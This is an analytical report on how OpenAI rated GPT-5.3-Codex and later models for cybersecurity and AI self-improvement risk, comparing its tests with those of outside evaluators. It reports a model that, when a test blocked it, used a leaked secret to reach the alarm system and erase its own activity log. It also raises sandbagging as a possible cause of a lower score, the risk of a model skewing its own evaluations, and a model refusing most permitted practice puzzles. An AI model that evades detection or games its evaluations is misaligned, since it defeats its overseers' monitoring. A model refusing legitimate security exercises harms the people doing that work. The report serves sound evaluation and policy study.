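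Counting a single success makes sense for an attack on a neglected network, but on a defended one, each of the 15 failures could alert somebody. Capture-the-flag scores are also biased towards peak performance. Only CVE-Bench measures consistency, and its targets are relatively easy, so none of the three tests shows whether GPT-5.3-Codex can do difficult things consistently. Yet OpenAI's study of past incidents found that severe harm required both advanced exploits and consistency.

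### Gains and unintended solutions

OpenAI's descriptions of individual attempts show the model's abilities better than the pass rate does. OpenAI picked out the three scenarios that no earlier model had solved.

In Binary Exploitation, the model had to take over a server that was running a modified program. It had to notice the modification by itself, find a copy of the program, work out where the flaw lay and exploit it, whereas a capture-the-flag puzzle would have told it which program to analyse. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them technical details that they would otherwise have had to discover.

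Medium Command and Control tests patience more than ingenuity. Command and control is how an attacker sends instructions to a compromised machine. In this scenario the connection is unstable, so the model has to keep checking which channels work, wait, and recover from interruptions. OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that can do this "reliably", though a recorded pass shows only that it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI also interpreted the results as a sign of greater long-horizon autonomy, which is relevant to the later dispute over misalignment safeguards.

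The third scenario, Firewall Evasion, depends on a vulnerability from 2025. OpenAI had meant to let models look it up online but ran the scenario without web access. GPT-5.3-Codex found the vulnerability by examining the service directly, which is harder than applying a published description. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed the same scenario a month later.

GPT-5.3-Codex twice succeeded in a way OpenAI had not planned, using secrets that a logging service in the test infrastructure exposed by mistake. In a scenario about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms, and the test blocked it from finishing. It then used an exposed secret to reach the alarm system, removed the record of its own activity and completed the task. In a scenario about eavesdropping on network traffic, it was supposed to find a weakness in the encryption but instead took a password from the logs.

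OpenAI corrected the mistake and tested the model again. In the eavesdropping scenario, the model found the intended weakness and passed. In the detection scenario, it kept looking for similar shortcuts, found none that worked, and failed. The 80 percent score therefore doesn't depend on either shortcut. If OpenAI had allowed the shortcut in the detection scenario, the total would have been 13 of 15, or 87 percent.

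OpenAI was right to record this solution as a failure, because the test was meant to measure whether the model could defeat the scenario's defences, and the model still couldn't. The weakness it used existed only because OpenAI had made an error in building the test. There is some case for counting the solution as a pass, since real attackers use whatever they find, real systems also leak secrets through their logs, and OpenAI itself described the behaviour as realistic. The episode also shows the risk of relying on pass rates. Together with Leaked Token, it makes three unintended solutions in two releases, and a tester who counted only captured flags would have missed all three.

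### Estimating the unpublished thresholds

Although OpenAI gives no numbers, models that fell on either side of the thresholds reveal roughly where they lie. GPT-5.4 Thinking is particularly useful. In March, OpenAI reported that it met every canary threshold even though it scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and Cyber Range. If OpenAI kept its thresholds and scoring the same from November to March, the following limits apply:

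- On capture-the-flag, the threshold was above 76 percent, because OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score too low.
- On CVE-Bench, it was above 87 percent, where GPT-5.2-Codex fell short, and below 90 percent.
- On Cyber Range, it was no higher than 73 percent of the 15 scenarios.

The range for CVE-Bench is only about as wide as the standard error of a single score, so a rerun could easily have moved GPT-5.2-Codex above the threshold or GPT-5.3-Codex below it. Because a model has to pass all three tests, a few lucky or unlucky runs on this one could decide whether OpenAI ruled out High.

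The estimate for Cyber Range is less certain because the test keeps changing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 82 percent on the 11 scenarios OpenAI used in December, more than GPT-5.3-Codex scored on the full 15. Either the older model had already passed the Cyber Range threshold and fell short only on the other tests, or OpenAI adjusted the threshold as it added harder scenarios. OpenAI has said only that earlier models missed the threshold on "one or more" of the three tests.

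Removing scenarios has the same kind of effect. In May 2026, OpenAI rated a faster model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and reported results on 13 scenarios, leaving out two that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. This lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 80 to 77 percent, although its results on the remaining scenarios had not changed. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored 77 percent, despite failing one of the basic scenarios. OpenAI still treated it as High because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

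### The gap between the tests and the definition

Even clear passes on all three tests would not cover the full definition of High. The framework's first route to High requires attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI concedes that Cyber Range does not yet include any, because it has no defences or monitoring that could interrupt an attack in progress. The networks also lack the old files and irrelevant machines that make the right path harder to find in a real office.

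OpenAI used the same wording in November, but it no longer fits perfectly because the new detection scenario has automated defences. The scenario temporarily locks out a model that sets off too many of them. It is probably the closest thing in the test to a hardened target, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. The model also failed the new scenario in which an attacker has to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still failed the hardest scenarios of these kinds, but found its range of successes consistent with High capability. The security company Irregular tested the model separately, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the company's own multi-stage scenarios.

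The tests leave a similar gap on the second route, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The capture-the-flag puzzles contain deliberately planted flaws. CVE-Bench uses real flaws, but they are straightforward ones in a class of software that OpenAI considers less important. In November, OpenAI said it was working on tests of whether a model can discover advanced and operationally critical vulnerabilities, but the February card includes none among OpenAI's own evaluations.

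OpenAI's conclusion that it "cannot rule out" High capability is therefore about as strong as these results allow. The model can, at least occasionally, carry out complicated attacks on weakly defended practice networks, and it can break into simple web applications most of the time. The results do not show that it could do the same to a company with a competent security team.

OpenAI published a more direct test, VulnLMP, with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model being tested spends several days searching for flaws in widely used real software, including web browsers, and pursues many lines of investigation at once. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 produced credible leads in hardened programs but no complete working exploit. It treated this as important evidence that the model was High and as evidence that it was not Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for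 Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating-system kernel during expert-led testing, and had built working exploits.

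## Outside cybersecurity tests and the decision to rate the model High

OpenAI's own tests did not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity capability, so outside evidence matters more than usual. Before launch, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the security company Irregular and to government institutes in the United States and Britain. Irregular saw much less progress than OpenAI did.

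### Irregular's results

Irregular used two kinds of test. The simpler kind, which it calls atomic challenges, consists of well-defined tasks in three areas: attacking a network, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection. According to OpenAI, the model had up to 1,000 turns per challenge and succeeded if it retrieved a hidden flag. Irregular ran each challenge several times and reported average success rates.

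| Area | GPT-5.2-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex clearly beat GPT-5.2-Codex only on network attacks. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had kept below High, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on evasion and beat it in the other two areas. Even the gain on network attacks may be small. OpenAI doesn't say how many challenges Irregular used in February, but Irregular used 22 in September. If the February set was the same size, each area would have about seven challenges, and a model that went from never solving one of them to always solving it would gain about 14 points in that area.

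The harder test is CyScenarioBench, in which the model must carry out a whole operation. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company studies real incidents, maps the attackers' choices as a tree of possible steps, and builds new networks in which a model must find its own way through. The environments contain monitoring tools that react to an attacker and simulated employees, some easier to trick than others. In some scenarios the model must find login details in a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps all of this private so that no model can have seen it in training. It concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defences and people of a real organisation.

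GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios. Irregular reports that it often made a sensible start, for example by identifying a plausible way into the network. But it lost track of what it was doing over several stages, or failed to change its approach when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular had earlier found that GPT-5.2-Codex also completed none.

Irregular concluded that the new model "appears materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex". OpenAI called the model "a clear step up from prior models" when describing its Cyber Range results. The system card includes Irregular's scores but not its conclusion.

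### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the difference may come from the harness, the software used to run each model. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in the command-line version of Codex but ran the two older models in its own harness. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that a good match between model and harness could change results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6.

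Some evidence suggests that the Codex harness held the new model back. OpenAI built Codex for programmers, who can answer its questions. In the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and Irregular had to restart it. But OpenAI designs Codex around its own models, which could have helped. Running all three models in the same harness would have shown whether Codex helped or hurt performance, but neither company reports doing so.

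The scoring also differs. Irregular's atomic scores are averages, while one success in 16 attempts is enough to pass a Cyber Range scenario. If a model's chance of success rises from zero to 10 percent, its average rises by only 10 points, but its chance of passing rises to 81 percent. Two testers could therefore reasonably describe the same improvement very differently. The difference in scoring can't explain the CyScenarioBench result, because the model had no successes there to average.

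A better explanation for the zero is that CyScenarioBench was too hard to register the progress OpenAI saw. Most Cyber Range scenarios have no active defences, and the new model's gains came mainly from long, fiddly attacks in those scenarios. It failed OpenAI's one scenario about avoiding detection, and it did no better than the older models on Irregular's evasion challenges. OpenAI's and Irregular's results therefore mostly agree where their tests overlap.

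The limit of 1,000 turns may also have affected the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released up to February 2026 on simulated multi-step attacks. It found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A test that stops early will therefore tend to underestimate what an attacker could achieve by letting a model run longer.

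### Government and independent measurements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) let the model work for much longer than Irregular did. Its specialists ran automated tests and used the model to look for unknown bugs in real open-source and proprietary software. According to OpenAI, they found some and will disclose them to the software's makers. CAISI observed that the model was still producing new results after 50 million or more tokens and tens of hours of analysis. To use 50 million tokens within Irregular's limit, the model would have had to average 50,000 a turn.

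CAISI's findings are the most direct evidence in the card on the framework's second route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's own tests used planted or known flaws. But OpenAI put CAISI's findings in the part of the card about safeguards, as support for giving defenders access, and did not cite them in its case for the rating. The account is also too short to be strong evidence on its own. OpenAI doesn't say how many bugs CAISI found, how serious they were, whether the model could exploit them, or how much the specialists steered it. A minor bug found with expert guidance would be weak evidence under a definition that requires automation.

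AISI tried to break the model's safeguards before launch and has also measured its hacking skill. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to eight that require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, as the most capable models of February 2026 on these tasks.

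Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its results of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.2 for Opus 4.6. Both models were above the trend since 2024, in which the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months. The result again depended heavily on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon was 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

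The trend helps reconcile Irregular's findings with OpenAI's. GPT-5.3-Codex came out about two months after GPT-5.2-Codex. If the time horizon doubles every 5.7 months, it would grow by about 28% in that time (2^(2/5.7) ≈ 1.28). Irregular could easily have missed an improvement of that size with only a few challenges in each area, especially after changing the harness. Overall, the outside evidence fits a model that was at the front of the field in February but only modestly better than its predecessor, and that could do much more when users spent more time and money.

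### The "cannot rule out" rule

Once GPT-5.3-Codex had met every canary threshold, OpenAI treated the model as High because the company could not rule that level out. It did not have to decide which description was right. Under this approach, a model gets the safeguards unless OpenAI can show that it is safe enough without them.

The case for this rule rests on how unequal the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is High, *M* the harm from missing this and releasing it without the extra safeguards, and *F* the cost of imposing them needlessly. Treating the model as High is the better choice if

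*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a company should add the safeguards whenever *p* is above 1 percent. A false alarm is also easier to correct, since OpenAI can relax a restriction but can't undo an attack. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, made a similar argument about defence in general a few weeks before the launch. He expected hacking to become limited by the number of tokens an attacker can afford rather than the number of skilled people, and thought it better to prepare for this needlessly than to be caught unprepared. Another reviewer praised the rule in an article that also accused OpenAI of breaking its framework on a different point.

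The main objection to a precautionary High rating is that it can overstate what a model can do. Irregular saw no successful multi-stage attack in its tests, and it describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* also calls the classification a precautionary step. Irregular did find that the model gave moderately skilled hackers a notable boost and was effective in "easing bottlenecks" on clearly defined tasks. But OpenAI's definition of High requires a model to remove bottlenecks, not just ease them, and a reader who sees only the rating would miss that difference.

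The rule is also less strict in practice than it sounds. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any capable model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. OpenAI applies the rule only once a model passes all three tests, so the rating depends on where the company sets its unpublished thresholds. Outside evidence already suggested that older models might belong above them. Heelan had agents based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write exploits in six scenarios. Together they produced more than 40, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios. Writing exploits is only part of the second route to High, but the result makes it harder to see how OpenAI could have ruled out that route for GPT-5.2 and not for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the rule has a fault here, it is probably that OpenAI began applying it too late.

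False alarms do cause harm, mostly to people doing legitimate security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested later OpenAI models on a hard version of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6 percent of the attempts and solved the other 9.4 percent. These are practice puzzles, so refusing them protects nobody directly. Both models were rated High, so the harm depends less on the rating than on the safeguards a company attaches to it.

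The safeguards help only for a limited time. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short hacking tasks. Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor or ban them, and they can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. For skills of this kind, restricting GPT-5.3-Codex therefore gave defenders about four months. That could still be very useful if they used the time to fix their systems, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time.

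### From High to Critical

OpenAI applied the rule again a month later, to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It was the first general-purpose model to launch with the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, so they now applied to ordinary ChatGPT conversations as well as programming. OpenAI justified the rating in the same words as before, although the model scored below GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and Cyber Range.

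On most of Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3-Codex. It did much better on CyScenarioBench and slightly better on network attacks (88 percent) and vulnerability research (73 percent), but worse on evasion. The table shows how OpenAI's models have done on CyScenarioBench and the atomic evasion challenges. Irregular used 11 scenarios in March and 10 in September, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

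| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success in scenarios | Evasion challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 1 | – | 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0 | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 11 | 11% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | 52% |

The jump from none to five within a month is unlikely to be luck. If GPT-5.3-Codex had had the same 11 percent average success rate as GPT-5.4 Thinking, its chance of failing all three runs at each of the 11 scenarios would have been about 2 percent at most. The harness may again explain part of the jump, since OpenAI doesn't say which one Irregular used in March. CyScenarioBench may also favour general models over ones specialised for programming, because it involves dealing with people as well as computers. In Irregular's own harness, GPT-5.2-Thinking solved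 a scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex did not, and it also did better on the atomic challenges.

By March, the best outside argument against the February rating no longer held, because OpenAI had a model that could sometimes complete Irregular's scenarios. If the company had waited for proof, it would have been putting its safeguards in place at about the time it needed them. But the same rating then covered everything from GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved none of the scenarios, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in more than a quarter of its attempts, so outsiders could tell from it which safeguards applied but very little about how capable a model was.

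In August, OpenAI applied the rule to the next threshold, Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and it announced this the next day. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training.

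A false alarm is more disruptive at this level because the safeguards apply during development and slow OpenAI's own research as well as its customers. That gives the company a stronger reason to replace "cannot rule out" with a definite answer. OpenAI had left the question open for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it confirmed within four weeks that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI also used different evidence for Astra. By then, it had retired the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because its models had become too good for them to be useful. It relied instead on newer benchmarks and on long trials against real software, in which its experts could supervise Astra but not offer ideas or direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such trials. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run code on the computer running it. The experts found that this version of the browser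 lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In the other trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Irregular was again more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current, real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which are central to both parts of the Critical definition. The test conditions again differed, as OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without the public internet. Even so, OpenAI has published details of only two hardened targets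 that Astra defeated, and the definition requires "many".

Astra's evasion score is no better than GPT-5.2-Codex's was nine months earlier. If Irregular's challenges measure evasion well, OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical without getting better at staying hidden. This suggests that alert defenders still have a good chance of noticing an attack, although they have less time to respond to a model that can break into a hardened system in half a day.

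## Why OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement

OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex on the basis of two tests. In cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a model that speeds up AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's staff can find and deal with them.

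### Two wordings of the threshold

The Preparedness Framework bases the High threshold for AI self-improvement on a model's impact. The model must help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each of them had a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024. The system card describes the threshold as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer", which leaves out OpenAI's researchers, the 2024 baseline and the word "impact". OpenAI had used almost the same sentence for GPT-5.2-Codex in December and used it again in March and April, so the wording wasn't a slip in one card.

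The card's wording describes a skill, which a company can test by giving the model an engineer's tasks and counting how many it completes. An impact also depends on how people use the model, so to measure it OpenAI would have to compare how much its researchers get done with and without the model. It could randomly choose which tasks researchers may use the model for, or track how long projects take.

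A model can have the impact without the skill. Suppose it speeds up a share *f* of a researcher's work by a factor of *s* and doesn't help with the rest. The researcher's overall speed then rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If the model does half of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the researcher finishes all of it about 1.8 times as fast. An equally productive human assistant would make the pair about twice as productive as the researcher alone. So a model that is useless for half of the job could come close to High under the framework's wording, although it would not be equivalent to an engineer.

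Conversely, a model with all the skills of a good engineer would have little impact if researchers spent most of their time waiting for computing power or checking what the model had written.

The threshold is also set against a 2024 baseline, and gains since then add up over many models. A model no better than its predecessor could therefore still be above the threshold if the predecessor already was. In the February card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking, both released just weeks earlier. That comparison does not measure how far OpenAI's researchers had come since 2024.

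### What a High rating would have changed

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, including multi-factor login, access limited to what each employee's job requires, checks on outside software, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires the same controls, and GPT-5.3-Codex was already rated High in both. A third High rating would have added no requirements for this model, so OpenAI had little to gain, at least in security costs, from ruling it out.

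A High rating would have served mainly as a warning. OpenAI writes in the framework that High capability suggests self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By that point, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical capability would require.

Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The acceleration must also be sustainable for several months. The late sign measures impact, and OpenAI could calculate it from its own release history.

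One critic of the card objected that High is a very high bar. The critic argued that if a model could fully do the job of a mid-career research engineer, OpenAI would be close to automating the research as a whole, leaving little time between High and Critical. The objection is stronger against the card's wording than against the framework's, which bases the threshold on impact. A model could help researchers as much as an assistant would well before it could replace an engineer, so the framework's threshold would probably give an earlier warning.

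### Monorepo-Bench

The first of the two tests, Monorepo-Bench, measures whether a model can reproduce the kind of pull request that engineers make to a large internal code repository. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. OpenAI gives the model the code as it stood before the change and a human-written description of what the change should do. The model edits the files using Python and the command line. It succeeds only if its code passes all of the hidden, human-written tests for that task.

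OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex performed similarly to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking. Its score was probably a little below 59 percent, since in March OpenAI reported 59.33 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking and described this as slightly higher than the comparison models.

That result is the best evidence in the card for a rating below High. An engineer who failed to make two out of five clearly described changes would not count as highly performant. The test is also easier than the job in one respect, because someone else has already decided what to build.

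In other respects it is harder, because a model can't ask a colleague what an ambiguous instruction means, and a hidden test can reject working code that does the job in an unexpected way. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the test rather than the model. The scores were bunched together. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 54 percent, only about five points below GPT-5.4 Thinking, and in April OpenAI found GPT-5.5 only slightly better than earlier models. By July, OpenAI had dropped Monorepo-Bench because it was "becoming saturated", meaning scores were approaching the highest level the test could usefully record. OpenAI did not say what that level was. If it was well below 100 percent, GPT-5.3-Codex was closer to a competent engineer than its score suggests.

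### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

The second test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, is much harder. It consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering. Each took a team there more than a day to solve, hence the name, and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some also affected the outcome of large training runs. A typical problem might be an unexpected drop in a model's performance, a strange measurement during training or a subtle bug. The model being tested gets the code and records from the original runs, and has to find and explain the cause.

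OpenAI wrote in February that GPT-5.3-Codex performed slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. The later cards give the scores.

| Model | Score | Successes, if OpenAI ran each problem six times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | 10 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.5% | 9 of 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | 7 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.16% | 5 of 120 |

Each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points, so a model that tried each problem once could score 5 or 10 percent but nothing in between. OpenAI must therefore have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. If it marked every attempt right or wrong, six attempts per problem is the smallest number that produces all four scores. The last column is based on six attempts marked this way.

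On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex differed by three successes in 120 attempts. As with CVE-Bench, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much nearly half the time. The whole gap could come from a single problem that the older model solved in five of six attempts and the newer one solved in two.

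The drop still bothered the critic who thought the threshold too high, because GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex at most other things. The critic wanted OpenAI to look very closely at the problems that only the old model had solved. One possible explanation was sandbagging, which Apollo Research tested for separately.

Chance is the more likely explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex scoring below GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.4 mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking by an even wider margin, and the smaller model is unlikely to be the better researcher. In April, GPT-5.5 also scored below 5.8 percent. Scores this close to zero had little connection to how capable the models were. The critic's request was still reasonable, and it would have taken little work to meet, since it involved reading the attempts at a handful of problems. OpenAI has not published results for individual problems.

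A low score can still be evidence against High capability, even if small differences between low scores mean nothing. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly couldn't routinely solve problems like these, but a mid-career research engineer might not have done so either. OpenAI chose the problems because they had stumped its teams for a day or more. It published human expert scores for the biology tests, but no score on these problems for a single engineer working alone with the same files. Without that baseline, it is unclear how far below the threshold 5.8 percent is.

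The test also turned out to be faulty. When OpenAI retired it in July, it said that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. It didn't say how many. Even if half were impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved only about 12 percent of the rest, so the fault doesn't overturn the February rating. But OpenAI based that rating on two tests, and by July it had found reasons to abandon both.

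### The tests missing from the February card

OpenAI had used more evidence for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which it put through four tests in December. Two were OpenAI-Proof Q&A and an earlier test based on the company's own pull requests. The other two required much longer projects.

MLE-Bench consists of competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given problem. OpenAI used 30 of them and normally gave the model 24 hours for each. The model passed if it did well enough to win at least a bronze medal. In PaperBench, the model has to reproduce a published AI research paper from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. OpenAI used ten papers, and GPT-5.2-Codex achieved the best result of any OpenAI model so far.

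The February card includes neither MLE-Bench nor PaperBench. In March, OpenAI said technical problems had kept it from reporting MLE-Bench scores for GPT-5.3-Codex. The March and April cards also omit PaperBench.

The omission matters because these were the tests closest to doing research. Monorepo-Bench tests whether a model can make a change that somebody has already specified, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether it can diagnose a problem, but reproducing a paper requires planning and carrying out a whole project. The predecessor had also just set a record on PaperBench. In February, OpenAI ran a narrower set of tests than it had seven weeks earlier, even though it described the new model as better at long tasks.

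### "Instrumental in creating itself"

On the day that OpenAI ruled out High, it also announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the announcement by OpenAI, the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose the results of tests. The company gave several examples:

- Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns over its course, analyse the quality of the model's interactions and propose fixes. It also built applications that let them see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones.
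- Engineers used it to adapt the harness to the new model, to find bugs in how the harness presented information to it, and to work out why the system was so rarely reusing stored results.
- During the launch, the model adjusted the number of processors in use as traffic rose and fell.
- A researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done in each turn. It devised simple text searches to detect clarifying questions, progress and users' reactions, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.
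- A data scientist built new data pipelines with the model, which then summarised findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

OpenAI added that the team was "blown away" by how much Codex had accelerated its own development. It wrote that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. Altman also wrote that using the model had let the team ship it much faster.

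Whether this contradicts the rating depends on the wording of the threshold, and under the card's wording it doesn't have to. In most of the examples, a person chose the question and used the answer, and the model did a well-defined piece of the work. A tool can be extremely useful in that role without being able to do an engineer's job. Some of the credit may also belong to older models, since OpenAI often writes only "Codex", a name that covers them too.

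The announcement is evidence on whether the model meets the framework's definition of High capability. If OpenAI's staff were working much faster, the company should have asked whether the gain matched the help a good research engineer would give, and whether it extended to every researcher or only to the team that builds Codex. OpenAI published no figures for hours saved, experiments run or projects finished sooner, and the self-improvement section of its card doesn't mention the model's part in its own development. The claim and the rating could both be true, but OpenAI didn't publish enough for readers to check.

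GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug its own training, yet it succeeded in only about one in 17 attempts at OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of debugging AI research. This is probably because the test contains only the worst problems, while most bugs in a training run are ordinary. In April, OpenAI introduced a test with 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out a month after GPT-5.3-Codex and scored slightly lower than it on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Models of about the same generation could therefore fail almost every time at research debugging or succeed about half the time, depending on which bugs OpenAI picked.

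If a model used to diagnose its own test results were misaligned, or just consistently wrong, it could also distort the measurements its developer uses to decide how to treat it. Anthropic, a rival developer, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for that model's own evaluations while short of time. It disclosed this and named the risk, whereas OpenAI presented much the same practice as a selling point.

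### How Anthropic ruled out its own threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex and had to make a similar decision. The relevant threshold in its safety policy is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. That job is more junior than the one in OpenAI's threshold, but Anthropic requires complete automation, so neither threshold is clearly lower.

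Anthropic had few automated tests left that could settle the question, because its models had become too good at them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic's reliance on the opinions of sixteen employees as an improvised basis for a safety decision, though he credited Anthropic with being open about it. His criticism was reasonable, because sixteen employees are a small group with a stake in the outcome, and a company that relies on their opinion has no fixed standard that it could fail. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, accepted the criticism but asked why it did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI. He was referring to OpenAI's conclusion about long-range autonomy, which it had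 also reached without a dedicated test.

OpenAI assessed self-improvement using scored tests and a threshold set in advance. Such measures are harder to skew than opinions, but the tests measured skills on isolated tasks. Anthropic's survey was subjective, but it drew on people who had used the model in their daily work and would notice a change in how fast research gets done. OpenAI could have asked its own researchers the same kind of question, and its announcement suggests that many of them had strong views.

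Anthropic also published far more: a 212-page system card and a separate report of about 50 pages on the risk of sabotage, compared with OpenAI's 33-page card. Page counts are a crude measure, and part of the difference is fair because GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised programming model and Opus 4.6 a general one. But Brown could criticise Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had described it. OpenAI reported the findings of each of its two self-improvement tests in one sentence and a chart, without stating the threshold for either, so outsiders had much less to criticise.

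### How OpenAI rated later models

OpenAI kept its next models below High as well, while it replaced most of the tests.

| Model | Date | Self-improvement tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | OpenAI pull requests, MLE-Bench, PaperBench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | The February tests and MLE-Bench | Below High |
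| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The March tests and research debugging | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Research debugging and four new or revised tests | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Same as July | Below the indicative threshold on research debugging |

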